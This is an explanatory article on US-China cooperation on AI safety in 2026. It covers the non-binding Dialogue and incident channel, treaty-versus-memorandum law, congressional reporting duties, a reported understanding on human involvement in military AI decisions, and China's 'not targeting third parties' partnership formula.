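# AI safety cooperation between the United States and China without binding commitments

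## What is cooperation without binding commitments?

AI safety cooperation between the United States and China consists of the talks, statements and practical arrangements through which the two governments try to reduce shared dangers from artificial intelligence. In September 2026 they set up a government dialogue on AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing the AI Dialogue (here, the Dialogue). They also agreed on an incident channel, a line of communication for serious AI incidents. Both are non-binding arrangements, meaning statements, memoranda, dialogues or channels that states agree to without creating a legal duty under international law. Neither is a treaty, which would normally contain binding commitments, undertakings that create such a duty.

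These two countries matter most because their companies build most of the world's strongest AI systems. Stanford University's AI Index credited the United States with 50 models and China with 30, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The United States leads at the frontier (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In an April 2026 test, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall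 behind*.

Other measures suggest a much smaller gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the distance between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the difference on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, fell from 15 per cent earlier in the year to 3 per cent in October, when DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. But two points near the top of one test can represent months of work, and only three of the 15 best models on LiveBench were Chinese. Seven to nine months is probably the best estimate of the gap in late 2026.

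That lag is short for safety purposes, since a dangerous ability that appears in an American system could appear in a Chinese one within a year. Washington also wants to keep its lead. US export controls, the licensing rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips and computing power, serve that aim, and Beijing calls them containment, a policy of limiting a rival's power. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down, and nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China, so a promise from Beijing has to cover many more firms.

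### The dangers under discussion

Governments use "AI safety" to refer to several different problems. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not authorise and cannot easily stop. Misuse means that a person or group uses a working system to do harm, above all to break into computer networks or to develop biological weapons. Accidents are failures in systems that are neither out of control nor misused, such as when software that runs part of a power grid fails or a targeting system mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. With military use, the worry is that AI speeds up a crisis or fires weapons without a human decision.

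The two governments' interests overlap more on some AI risks than on others. Neither gains from an AI system that nobody controls, or from a terrorist with a pathogen. Cooperating on cyberattacks is harder, because each government also spies on the other through computer networks and is unlikely to describe its own methods.

Open-weight models also make misuse harder to prevent, because anyone can download and run them and developers cannot recall the copies. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that open models trailed the leading ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the institute warned that open models' growing capabilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, though the joint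 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that one of them, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was well below the best systems at cyber tasks.

### Telling a treaty from a non-binding arrangement

To decide whether an agreement is binding, lawyers look first at intent. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, is drafting guidance on the subject. Fife (2026), the chair of its drafting committee, set out the first provisional conclusions in June in *Non-legally binding international agreements*. They define a non-binding agreement as a written one between states or international organisations that does not, as such, create rights or obligations or have other binding effects under international law. A clause disclaiming legal force is "normally sufficient" to settle the question, but may not be if other provisions contradict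 it. Fife mentions the difficult case of a text that has both a disclaimer and a clause on settling disputes. Without a disclaimer, lawyers have to weigh the evidence as a whole.

The American test, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), also depends on intent. Its example of a text with political and moral weight but no legal force is the Helsinki Final Act, the declaration on security in Europe that East and West signed in 1975. Such a text leaves existing law in place, so two governments that signed a non-binding pledge about air strikes would still have to follow the laws of war.

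Wording is evidence of intent, but it is less reliable than people expect. The usual rule of thumb is that "shall" marks a treaty and "will" marks something weaker. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, follows this rule in *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, which has a table replacing "shall" with "will", "agree" with "decide", "Party" with "Participant", and "enter into force" with "come into effect". The US State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs, however, cautions in its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* that for the United States "will" does not necessarily make a commitment non-binding, and recommends "should", "intend to" or "expect to". A document's title is also weak evidence, since the United States has signed memoranda of understanding that it considers binding. Documents with China pose a further difficulty because each of these verbs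 needs a Chinese equivalent of the same strength.

The last test is how the text is approved under domestic law. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification. A non-binding arrangement needs neither. But a text can be binding without a Senate vote, because presidents also conclude "executive agreements", which bind the country internationally without going to the Senate as treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) found that in every legal justification for a non-binding text published through July 2026, the State Department relied solely on the president's constitutional authority over foreign affairs.

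### What Congress gets to see

The executive must tell Congress about some of the commitments it makes alone. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required it to report international agreements, and a 2022 amendment extended that duty to some non-binding texts. Each month, the Secretary of State must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of every "qualifying non-binding instrument" finalised in the previous month, along with the legal authority for it. At least every 120 days, the State Department must publish the texts that have taken effect, except for exempt categories such as those with classified content.

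Under the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements; transmission to Congress* (2022), a non-binding text qualifies for transmission to Congress if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee writes to the Secretary of State about it. In April 2025, the Senate committee's senior minority member wrote about an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department then handed over the diplomatic notes.

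A written AI arrangement with China would probably meet the significance standard, since the regulation's factors include public interest and importance to relations with another country. But much could still go unreported to Congress. Under the same regulation, officials will in most cases not submit a text that records the general outcomes of a meeting between senior officials if they publish it within 30 days. This exception does little harm, because anyone can read the published text.

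The exemption for the Pentagon, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies is more serious. Non-binding texts that rest on their authorities fall outside the reporting duty, and a letter from a committee chair does not change that. A hotline between the two militaries could therefore be exempt, even though a similar line run by diplomats would be covered. A text is not exempt merely because it concerns military matters. The State Department reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI, for example. Spoken promises are another weak spot, because the law requires officials to put binding oral agreements into writing, but the Congressional Research Service finds no similar explicit rule for non-binding ones.

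### One pledge in six forms

Suppose the two governments wanted to promise that humans approve every major strike. The pledge and all the wording below are invented. The forms run from weakest to strongest, with a treaty last for comparison.

| Form | How the pledge might read |
|---|---|
| Parallel unilateral statements | Washington: "Humans approve every major strike by US forces." Beijing publishes a similar sentence about its own forces, on another day. |
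| Joint political statement | "The two leaders affirmed that humans should approve every major strike." |
| Regular dialogue | "The two sides intend to discuss twice a year how their forces keep human approval over major strikes." |
| Notification channel | "Each side intends to inform the other at once if one of its systems launches a major strike without human approval." |
| Shared technical practice | "Both sides intend to build systems that cannot release a weapon in a major strike until an officer has confirmed the order, and to log each confirmation." |
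| Memorandum | "The Participants intend to ensure that an officer approves every major strike. This Memorandum creates no legally binding rights or obligations." |
| Treaty | "Each Party shall ensure that an officer approves every major strike." |

Only the treaty clearly creates a legal duty. Further down the list, each government accepts more from the other, and a failure becomes easier to notice. With parallel statements, each government interprets its own words and owes the other no explanation. A joint statement gives them a single wording. The State Department paper *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character* describes such texts as a common way to announce the results of diplomatic exchanges. In a dialogue, officials return to the subject on a schedule and have to face questions about it. The notification channel is the first form designed to produce new information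 when something goes wrong, and shared technical practice changes the weapons system itself.

A memorandum can put all of this in one signed document and set terms for withdrawal. Under the model in DFAT's guidance, either side can withdraw on six months' written notice, and the two sides resolve disputes through consultation, never through a tribunal.

The order is rough, since a memorandum that nobody carries out does less than a hotline that operators answer at any hour. Governments can also combine several forms.

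A stronger pledge also has to be more exact. Its drafters would have to decide whether a strike is "major" because of the weapon, the target or the number of people it may kill, and whether an officer who approves a list of 200 targets at once has approved every strike. American officials read vagueness as a sign that the parties do not mean to bind themselves; the regulation's example is a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system". A more precise pledge is therefore more likely to look binding. Under the same regulation, continuing cooperation, including exchanges of information, may also amount to a binding agreement, so the two governments would be wise to state explicitly that a detailed notification scheme is not binding.

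### Terms for the relationship

An alliance is a formal tie with a promise of military support, usually against a threat from some other state. The United States has one with Japan. A partnership, in Chinese diplomatic usage, is a named, graded relationship with another state that carries no duty of mutual defence, and Beijing attaches to it the third-party principle, its stated rule that a partnership does not target any country outside it. Alignment is the broader word, for security cooperation between states with or without an alliance treaty. (AI researchers use "alignment" for something else, getting a system to pursue the aims its designers intend.)

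The United States and China are attempting something more modest on AI than the word "cooperation" usually suggests. The closest term is "confidence-building measure", a step such as a notification or a hotline that lowers the risk of misreading the other side. Such measures do not require friendship. In the Helsinki Final Act, Cold War adversaries promised to announce large military manoeuvres in advance.

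Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, whether the other side keeps its word. Announced manoeuvres are fairly easy to verify, because tens of thousands of soldiers show up on satellite images. The pledge on strikes is harder to verify, because from outside, a missile that an officer approved looks the same as one that a computer launched. The proof is in command records that neither military is likely to show the other.

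Diplomats also distinguish talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks, such as the Dialogue, are between governments. Track 2 talks are between unofficial experts, such as academics and retired officers, whose statements commit nobody. An argument over what counts as a "major strike" could well start in Track 2, where a retired general can propose a definition and withdraw it the next day.

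## What have the two governments agreed on AI?

The United States and China have each put two AI agreements in writing, one to hold the Dialogue and one to set up the incident channel. Both date from September 2026, and the Chinese version is three sentences long. American officials have since described much more, including exchanges on how to test new models and an understanding that people must take part in major military decisions. The evidence for that understanding is a television interview that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave in November.

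### From Woodside to Lima, 2023–2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first agreed to government talks on AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva the following May, lasted a day and produced no joint statement. The American delegation, from the National Security Council and the State Department, raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry, objected to American restrictions on its technology. The two governments did not hold a second round under Biden.

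The two governments found it easier to agree at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese draft on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Both were adopted without a vote. Each government could support the other's text with little risk, because such resolutions are recommendations and both drafts covered only civilian uses of AI.

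The most specific promise of the Biden years came in Lima in November 2024, two months before Biden left office, when he and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting, but neither explained what control means in practice. If software issues the warning and draws up the list of responses, and a president has only a few minutes to choose one, the president controls the decision only in a limited sense.

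### Beijing, May 2026

President Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026 revived government talks. The White House fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opened with the two leaders' wish for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a reporter at a daily briefing that Trump and Xi had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. The account by China's state news agency, Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no date, agenda or lead ministry for the dialogue. Guo called the countries "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together on developing and governing the technology.

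Guo described two powers governing AI together, but Bessent expected the United States to set the terms. In a CNBC interview covered in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubted that there would be any discussions if China were ahead in the technology. He said the United States would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world". Officials who hold these two views can still have a useful meeting, but the difference would matter if they tried to agree on a common standard, because Beijing is unlikely to endorse one that Washington has advertised as American values.

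Treasury Secretary Bessent speaks for Washington on AI safety, probably in part because he already led the trade talks with China. Another reason is the Treasury's work with banks. In the same interview, he said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch weaknesses in their software, and that he expected Google and OpenAI to make jumps in capability similar to that of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. He has said elsewhere that he wants the guardrails to keep powerful models away from malicious non-state groups.

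Specialists were cautious about what had changed. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, described the new channels for consultation as having "uncertain promise". A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was warmer. It credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries, though at that point the framework consisted of an agreement to talk.

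### New York, September 2026

The talks began four months later, as part of trade negotiations. Over the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, were due to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead official on trade with the United States. According to The Korea Times' *US Treasury's Bessent to discuss AI, rare earths with China's He* (2026), the agenda also included an extension of the tariff truce, the supply of rare-earth magnets and Chinese controls on the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

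Bessent said beforehand that he expected to cover "both open- and closed-weight models" (developers keep closed-weight models on their own servers). He was also open to discussing how to avoid shared risks and the "bifurcation of our two systems", a split into separate American and Chinese technologies. The two countries' technologies are already mixed. The Korea Times noted that American companies increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because they can be cheaper. Even a US government website was using a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to help people search proposed federal regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of maliciously copying Anthropic's technology.

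A joint slowdown does not seem to have been on the American list. Bessent told a House committee that week that AI companies should decide for themselves whether to slow down, and that the way to make them careful was to hold them liable for what they build.

On 24 September, He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, said at a press conference that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had already held talks in Geneva more than two years earlier, but outside the trade mechanism and under another American president. He Yadong did not say what the officials had discussed about AI. On the American side, Bessent had concentrated on creating the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to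 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

An advantage of placing AI under the trade consultations is that they already had senior officials, a record of regular meetings and direct access to both leaders, none of which the Geneva talks developed. But trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, and a government angry about tariffs or magnets could hold up the AI talks along with everything else. Neither side has published a list of its AI delegates, so it is also unclear how many participants knew how frontier models are tested.

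### Washington, September 2026

Before Xi arrived, Trump lowered expectations by writing on social media that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too. Xi, speaking at the White House on 24 September, instead said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks. They are compatible if Trump meant only that he wanted no new regulation, and he did say at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

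Each government published its own account of the summit's results. The White House posted its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. AI is the seventh of the eight items in the Chinese document.

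The American wording below comes from quotations in Berkowitz and Khaleej Times, and from the Russian translation in *США и Китай договорились создать канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ*, a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA.

| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
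| Status | Already set up | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Word for the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI", with no mention of an agreement on terms |

The two passages match so closely that officials must have worked from a common draft. Most of the differences are small. One text has "by November", which would have allowed an October meeting, and the other has "in November", but a November meeting satisfies both. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments evidently count an earlier one, presumably the session in New York.

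The two governments' accounts differ on what to call the technology. Trump considers "artificial intelligence" an unfortunate and inaccurate term, and on 29 September he signed an executive order to replace it, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the American text, Xi agreed to the new term, but the Chinese ministry's list, published hours later, uses "AI" throughout. Perhaps Xi did not object to the term and the White House recorded that as consent.

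The two names refer to essentially the same thing, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. Researchers normally reserve the term for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, and a dialogue limited to those would have little to discuss in 2026. The difference in names still exposes a weakness in the arrangement, which is that each government wrote its own account and neither version takes precedence if they differ on something more important. Treaties usually specify which language versions are authentic, so that lawyers can argue from a fixed text.

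The documents are among the less formal kinds of non-binding arrangement. The regular dialogue and notification channel they announce are fairly ambitious, but the two governments announced them in parallel, unsigned statements. The Chinese text uses "agree", a verb more typical of treaties, but this is weak evidence of a wish to be bound, especially since the word appears in a list of summit results that ends with an item on pandas. The State Department probably does not have to send the American fact sheet to Congress, because published summaries of what senior officials discussed are exempt.

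Both governments left the main terms open. The Chinese text does not specify which ministry leads the Dialogue, who attends or how often it meets. Some people had already likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would tell the other.

The AI channel may also overlap with communication between the two militaries. Below its eight numbered items, the Chinese text adds that the armed forces will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an autonomous Chinese drone flew at an American ship, officers might use the military line and diplomats the AI channel, and neither document specifies which group should make the call.

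CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the working groups that came out of it. That assessment seems fair for AI as well. The two governments agreed in May to talk. By the end of September they had talked once, set a month for the next exchange and stated in writing that they intend to warn each other about incidents.

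### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the Dialogue in a speech at a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations dinner in New York. The Treasury released the prepared text, which Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarised at length. He spoke mostly about trade and mentioned an AI channel as one of several new ones, alongside a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

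Bessent gave the Dialogue two aims, guarding against shared risks and preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". It is unclear whether he meant political systems, militaries or sets of AI models, and each would call for different experts. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to share "best practices" on how to test the strongest models before developers release them, and on how to keep human judgment "firmly in command". The September texts did not mention such an exchange.

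Bessent's words, "we also expect to exchange", described a plan for the talks in the State Department's usual non-binding phrasing. China may well share that plan, since testing practices are a natural subject for a dialogue on risks. But the Chinese text of September mentions only an exchange of views, which a government can hold without handing over any tests.

Bessent also gave more detail about the incident channel. In the September texts, it was for "incidents". In his version, either country could promptly alert the other to *serious* incidents involving *its models*. This excludes minor failures, but "its models" could mean models that a country's companies built or models that its people are running, and with open-weight systems these are often different. If a Chinese model failed while an American hospital was running it, for example, it would be unclear which government had to alert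 the other.

Xinhua reported less of the plan than the Treasury did. Its article, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), changed Bessent's "SI" back to "artificial intelligence" and included the two general aims, but left out the exchange on testing and the alerts. It also said that the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue, whereas Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that work had begun "by establishing" it. The Xinhua article is a short news item about a gala dinner, so its omissions are weak evidence of Chinese policy.

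Bessent presented the AI talks as a way for competitors to handle risk together. "We should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China", he said, and he warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. His tone was very different in May, when he spoke about rolling out American values, although he was also addressing a different audience.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

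Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the margins of the APEC summit of Pacific economies. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. In the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) relayed from Xinhua, Xi called on the two countries to strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and to make sure that AI always remains under human control. The account also covers trade, drugs, fraud and Taiwan, but it doesn't mention AI in military decisions.

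Bessent reported such an understanding the next day. Back from Shenzhen, he told CNBC that it was among the main achievements of Trump's trip. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* carried his words, and they contain at least three versions of the promise:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
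- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first would cover nearly everything an armed force does with AI, down to routing supply trucks. The second covers only "major" actions, and Bessent did not say what makes an action major. The third is narrower still because it covers only the launch. A general could order an offensive in the morning and let software choose the targets for the rest of the day, and a human would still have been involved in launching it. "Involved" is also a low standard, since it includes an officer who only glances at a screen.

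The wording also leaves out large areas of modern conflict. A cyberattack on a port might count as a major military operation, as espionage, or as something neither government would acknowledge. Ships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. Any serious version of the pledge would need an exception for such defensive weapons and limits on what it covers.

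Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US government broadcaster VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. He said that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also complained that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or widen a war. This second criticism is probably more useful, because negotiators can hardly define "major" until they know which accidents they are trying to prevent.

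VOA also established that no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding. Xi's phrase about human control is consistent with it, but also with almost any position on AI, and he had used much the same words in Washington two months earlier. The Chinese account does not mention weapons. The leaders may have discussed the matter exactly as Bessent described, and Beijing may have chosen not to publicise it. It is also possible that Trump made the point, Xi agreed in general terms and Bessent took this to be a deal. Bessent's account carries some weight because he is a senior official who had just come back from the meeting, but he is not the defence secretary and his remarks were unscripted.

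The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it called for human *control* of the decision to use them, and both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding is much broader, but in the public record it falls short even of parallel statements, since so far only one government has described what both are supposed to have promised.

If the promise was only spoken, Congress may have no text to demand. Its members seem to have learned of the understanding from CNBC, as the public did.

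In the same interview Bessent dismissed the idea that rivalry would get in the way, saying that keeping a human involved in a major military operation had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Trump was no keener on rules than he had been in September. At the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which he called "almost completely good", though he said "we have to watch it".

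The September texts had also promised another exchange under the Dialogue around this time. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and the two leaders did discuss AI there. But a conversation between presidents is a poor substitute for a session in which officials work through testing methods or rules for an alert. By late November there appeared to be no public report of a separate session. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange. If neither happened, the only dated promise in the Chinese text lapsed within ten weeks, though nobody outside the two governments could be certain of this.

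### Miami, December 2026

The two leaders' next opportunity to meet is the G20 summit, which the United States hosts in Miami in December. Trump and Xi said in September that they intended to attend each other's summits, and Bessent told his New York audience to expect their fourth meeting of the year in Miami. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. On AI, the understanding about military use could be tested soonest. If both governments' accounts of the Miami meeting included the same sentence about human involvement, that understanding would at least have the standing that the nuclear statement gained in Lima.

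## What does China mean by not targeting third parties?

Chinese diplomats describe some of China's closest relationships with a set formula that ends with the third-party principle. At his annual press conference in March 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and Russia keep to "the principle of non-alliance, non-confrontation and not targeting any third party", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2026).

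Beijing uses this formula to explain how two powerful countries can work closely together without threatening anyone else. Washington and Beijing would have to do something similar on AI. But China no longer designates the United States a partner, and neither of the September 2026 texts on AI includes the formula.

### The formula, word by word

"Non-alliance" means that neither country promises to fight for the other. Translators also render the Chinese term, *bu jiemeng*, as "non-alignment". This translation is confusing, because China and Russia are aligned in the sense that they cooperate on security and hold joint military exercises. In *What “Partnerships” Does China Have?*, a 2023 article for a Communist Party newspaper, Xiang Haoyu contrasts an alliance, which needs a "mandatory and binding covenant", with a partnership, which two countries can shape as they like. Xiang works at the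 China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank.

A partnership can still contain binding commitments. Article 9 of the 2001 friendship treaty between China and Russia requires them to consult immediately if either faces a threat of aggression. Unlike an alliance treaty, it doesn't oblige them to do anything beyond consulting.

"Non-confrontation" concerns how the two partners treat each other. This part of the formula mattered to both sides because Chinese and Soviet troops had fought over their border in 1969. In the 2001 treaty, China and Russia also promised not to use force, including nuclear weapons, against each other.

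"Not targeting any third party" is a claim about purpose. Wang (2017) said in *Work Together to Build Partnerships and Pursue Peace and Development* that the kind of partnership China wants "does not target an imagined enemy or any third party". Chinese diplomats can say that a joint naval exercise was aimed at nobody even if it alarms Japan. Outsiders cannot check the purpose of the exercise, so the principle reassures only those who already trust China to some degree.

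Officials also use the phrase to warn other countries not to interfere. On 7 September 2026, Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, assured other countries that China's cooperation with Venezuela was no threat to them, but also said that it was no concern of theirs and "should not be disrupted by any third party".

### From Moscow's ally to a network of partners

Chinese writers tend to date China's non-alignment policy earlier than it began. In *Blossoming Partnerships*, an article for the state magazine Beijing Review, An (2015) calls non-alignment a core principle since the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. Xiang dates it to the 1950s. But in February 1950 Mao Zedong's government signed a military alliance with the Soviet Union that formally lasted 30 years.

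A better starting date is September 1982, when the party leader Hu Yaobang told the Twelfth Party Congress that China would never attach itself to any big power or group of powers. China had joined the socialist camp in 1949 and, after quarrelling with the Soviet Union, had moved closer to the United States. The "independent foreign policy" of 1982 was meant to end this dependence on one superpower against the other. China kept one formal alliance, the 1961 treaty with North Korea, which includes a promise of military help.

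China began forming "strategic partnerships" after the Cold War, the first with Brazil in 1993. *China's strategic partnership diplomacy* (Feng and Huang, 2014) suggests that Beijing rushed into the partnership with Brazil to repair its image after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and that the partnership then lay dormant for over a decade. The partnership with Russia, which began in April 1996, mattered far more. In article 22 of their 2001 treaty, China and Russia stated that the treaty was not directed against any third country, so the third-party principle can appear in binding texts as well as in speeches.

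Xi Jinping turned these separate ties into a programme. At a party conference on foreign affairs in November 2014, he called for a global network of partnerships and told officials to make more friends while remaining non-aligned. By An's count, China then had partnerships with 67 countries and five regions or regional organisations. According to Xiang, by late 2023 it had more than 20 types of partnership, covering nearly 100 of the 182 countries with which it had diplomatic relations.

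The titles range from Jamaica's "friendly partnership" to Pakistan's "all-weather strategic cooperative partnership". Xiang admits that China has no strict criteria for awarding them and negotiates each one. Feng and Huang report that foreign ministry officials once stopped a government-backed newspaper from printing a full list, for fear of upsetting countries left off it.

### What Beijing gains from the formula

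The most obvious benefit is that China doesn't have to fight other countries' wars. Iran is a strategic partner of China, but Beijing owed it no military help when the United States and Israel struck it in early 2026. Wang called for a ceasefire. China wants "influence without alliance burdens", Liu writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

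China can also be a partner to both sides of a conflict. Xiang's list includes Russia and Ukraine, and India and Pakistan. A defence pact with one side would alarm the other and might make it an enemy. The third-party principle lets Beijing tell each side that China's dealings with the other are harmless.

Partnership texts also protect China. In joint statements between 2011 and 2013, Mongolia, Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan each agreed with China that neither side would join an alliance against the other or let a third party use its territory against the other. Of 20 founding declarations that Feng and Huang examined, 17 mentioned Taiwan or the "One China" policy. So although a partner may not have promised to defend China, it has usually taken a position on Taiwan. That issue matters a great deal to the people of Taiwan, who took no part in the negotiations.

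Finally, the formula gives Beijing a way to criticise American alliances without naming them. In his 2017 speech, Wang contrasted "dialogue and partnership" with "confrontation and alliance". An calls alliances an outmoded approach that "features confrontation aimed at an outside party". At the March 2026 press conference, Wang said that "exclusive blocs and circles" outside the United Nations were unpopular and would not last.

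This criticism is weaker than it sounds. The North Atlantic Treaty names no enemy either, and it obliges members to help one another only after an armed attack. Governments that join an American alliance generally say they want protection, often from a neighbour. Beijing has a stronger argument when it points out that a standing alliance needs a threat to justify its cost, and that China has increasingly become that threat. The formula's wording cannot settle this dispute, because both sides say they target nobody.

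### The Chinese argument over alliances

Some Chinese scholars think the policy has outlived its purpose. The best known is Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University. In The New York Times in 2011, he argued that China and the United States were competing over who had more high-quality friends, and that China needed better diplomatic and military relationships than the United States had. He has since called for giving up non-alliance altogether. In his view, it suited a weak China that could not protect anyone. If a strong China offers its neighbours trade but no security, they will look to the United States for security and probably side with it in a crisis.

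The case for partnerships rested partly on circumstances. Feng and Huang summarise a 1999 article by another Chinese scholar, Chen Zhimin, who compared five strategies. He argued that China was too weak to act alone, and too large and independent to follow a stronger power. It could not rely mainly on international organisations because it had yet to join several major ones. It also faced no threat urgent enough to require alliances against the United States. He therefore favoured partnerships, supplemented by some balancing of power. China is much stronger now and its relations with Washington are worse, so at least two of these reasons have weakened.

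Other scholars have proposed "quasi-allies" or "strategic pivots", special relationships that fall somewhere between a partnership and an alliance. When Feng and Huang wrote in 2014, the idea had not moved beyond academic circles. They also observed that Beijing did not want an alliance with Russia, or closer ties with it at the expense of relations with other major powers.

The two camps disagree mainly about what China would gain or risk by offering security guarantees. Yan thinks they would win partners' loyalty. The risk is that they would also draw China into its partners' wars, since a defence pact with Pakistan could commit China to fighting India. But partners also learn from how China responds when one of them is attacked, and Yan's argument gets stronger if China offers only statements.

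An acknowledges that officials as well as scholars had raised doubts about non-alignment. Xi settled the matter as policy in a 2014 speech, and Wang's remarks in March 2026 show that the official position has not changed.

### Where the United States fits

The United States almost became a strategic partner of China. In October 1997, Presidents Jiang Zemin and Bill Clinton declared that they would build toward a "constructive strategic partnership". In the same statement, China called Taiwan the most important and sensitive question between them, and the United States reaffirmed its One China policy. After George W. Bush took office, he and Jiang spoke only of a "constructive relationship of cooperation" in Shanghai in 2001. In 2014, Feng and Huang still counted the relationship as a strategic partnership "in the making", but said it had largely failed to produce results.

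Beijing has since tried other names for its relationship with the United States. As vice-president in 2012, Xi proposed a "new type of major-power relationship", which he later explained as no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and win-win cooperation. In 2017, Wang still referred loosely to "major partners like the United States, Russia and the EU". But Xiang acknowledged in 2023 that the official label for the United States no longer contained the word "partner", and he blamed Western countries with a Cold War mentality.

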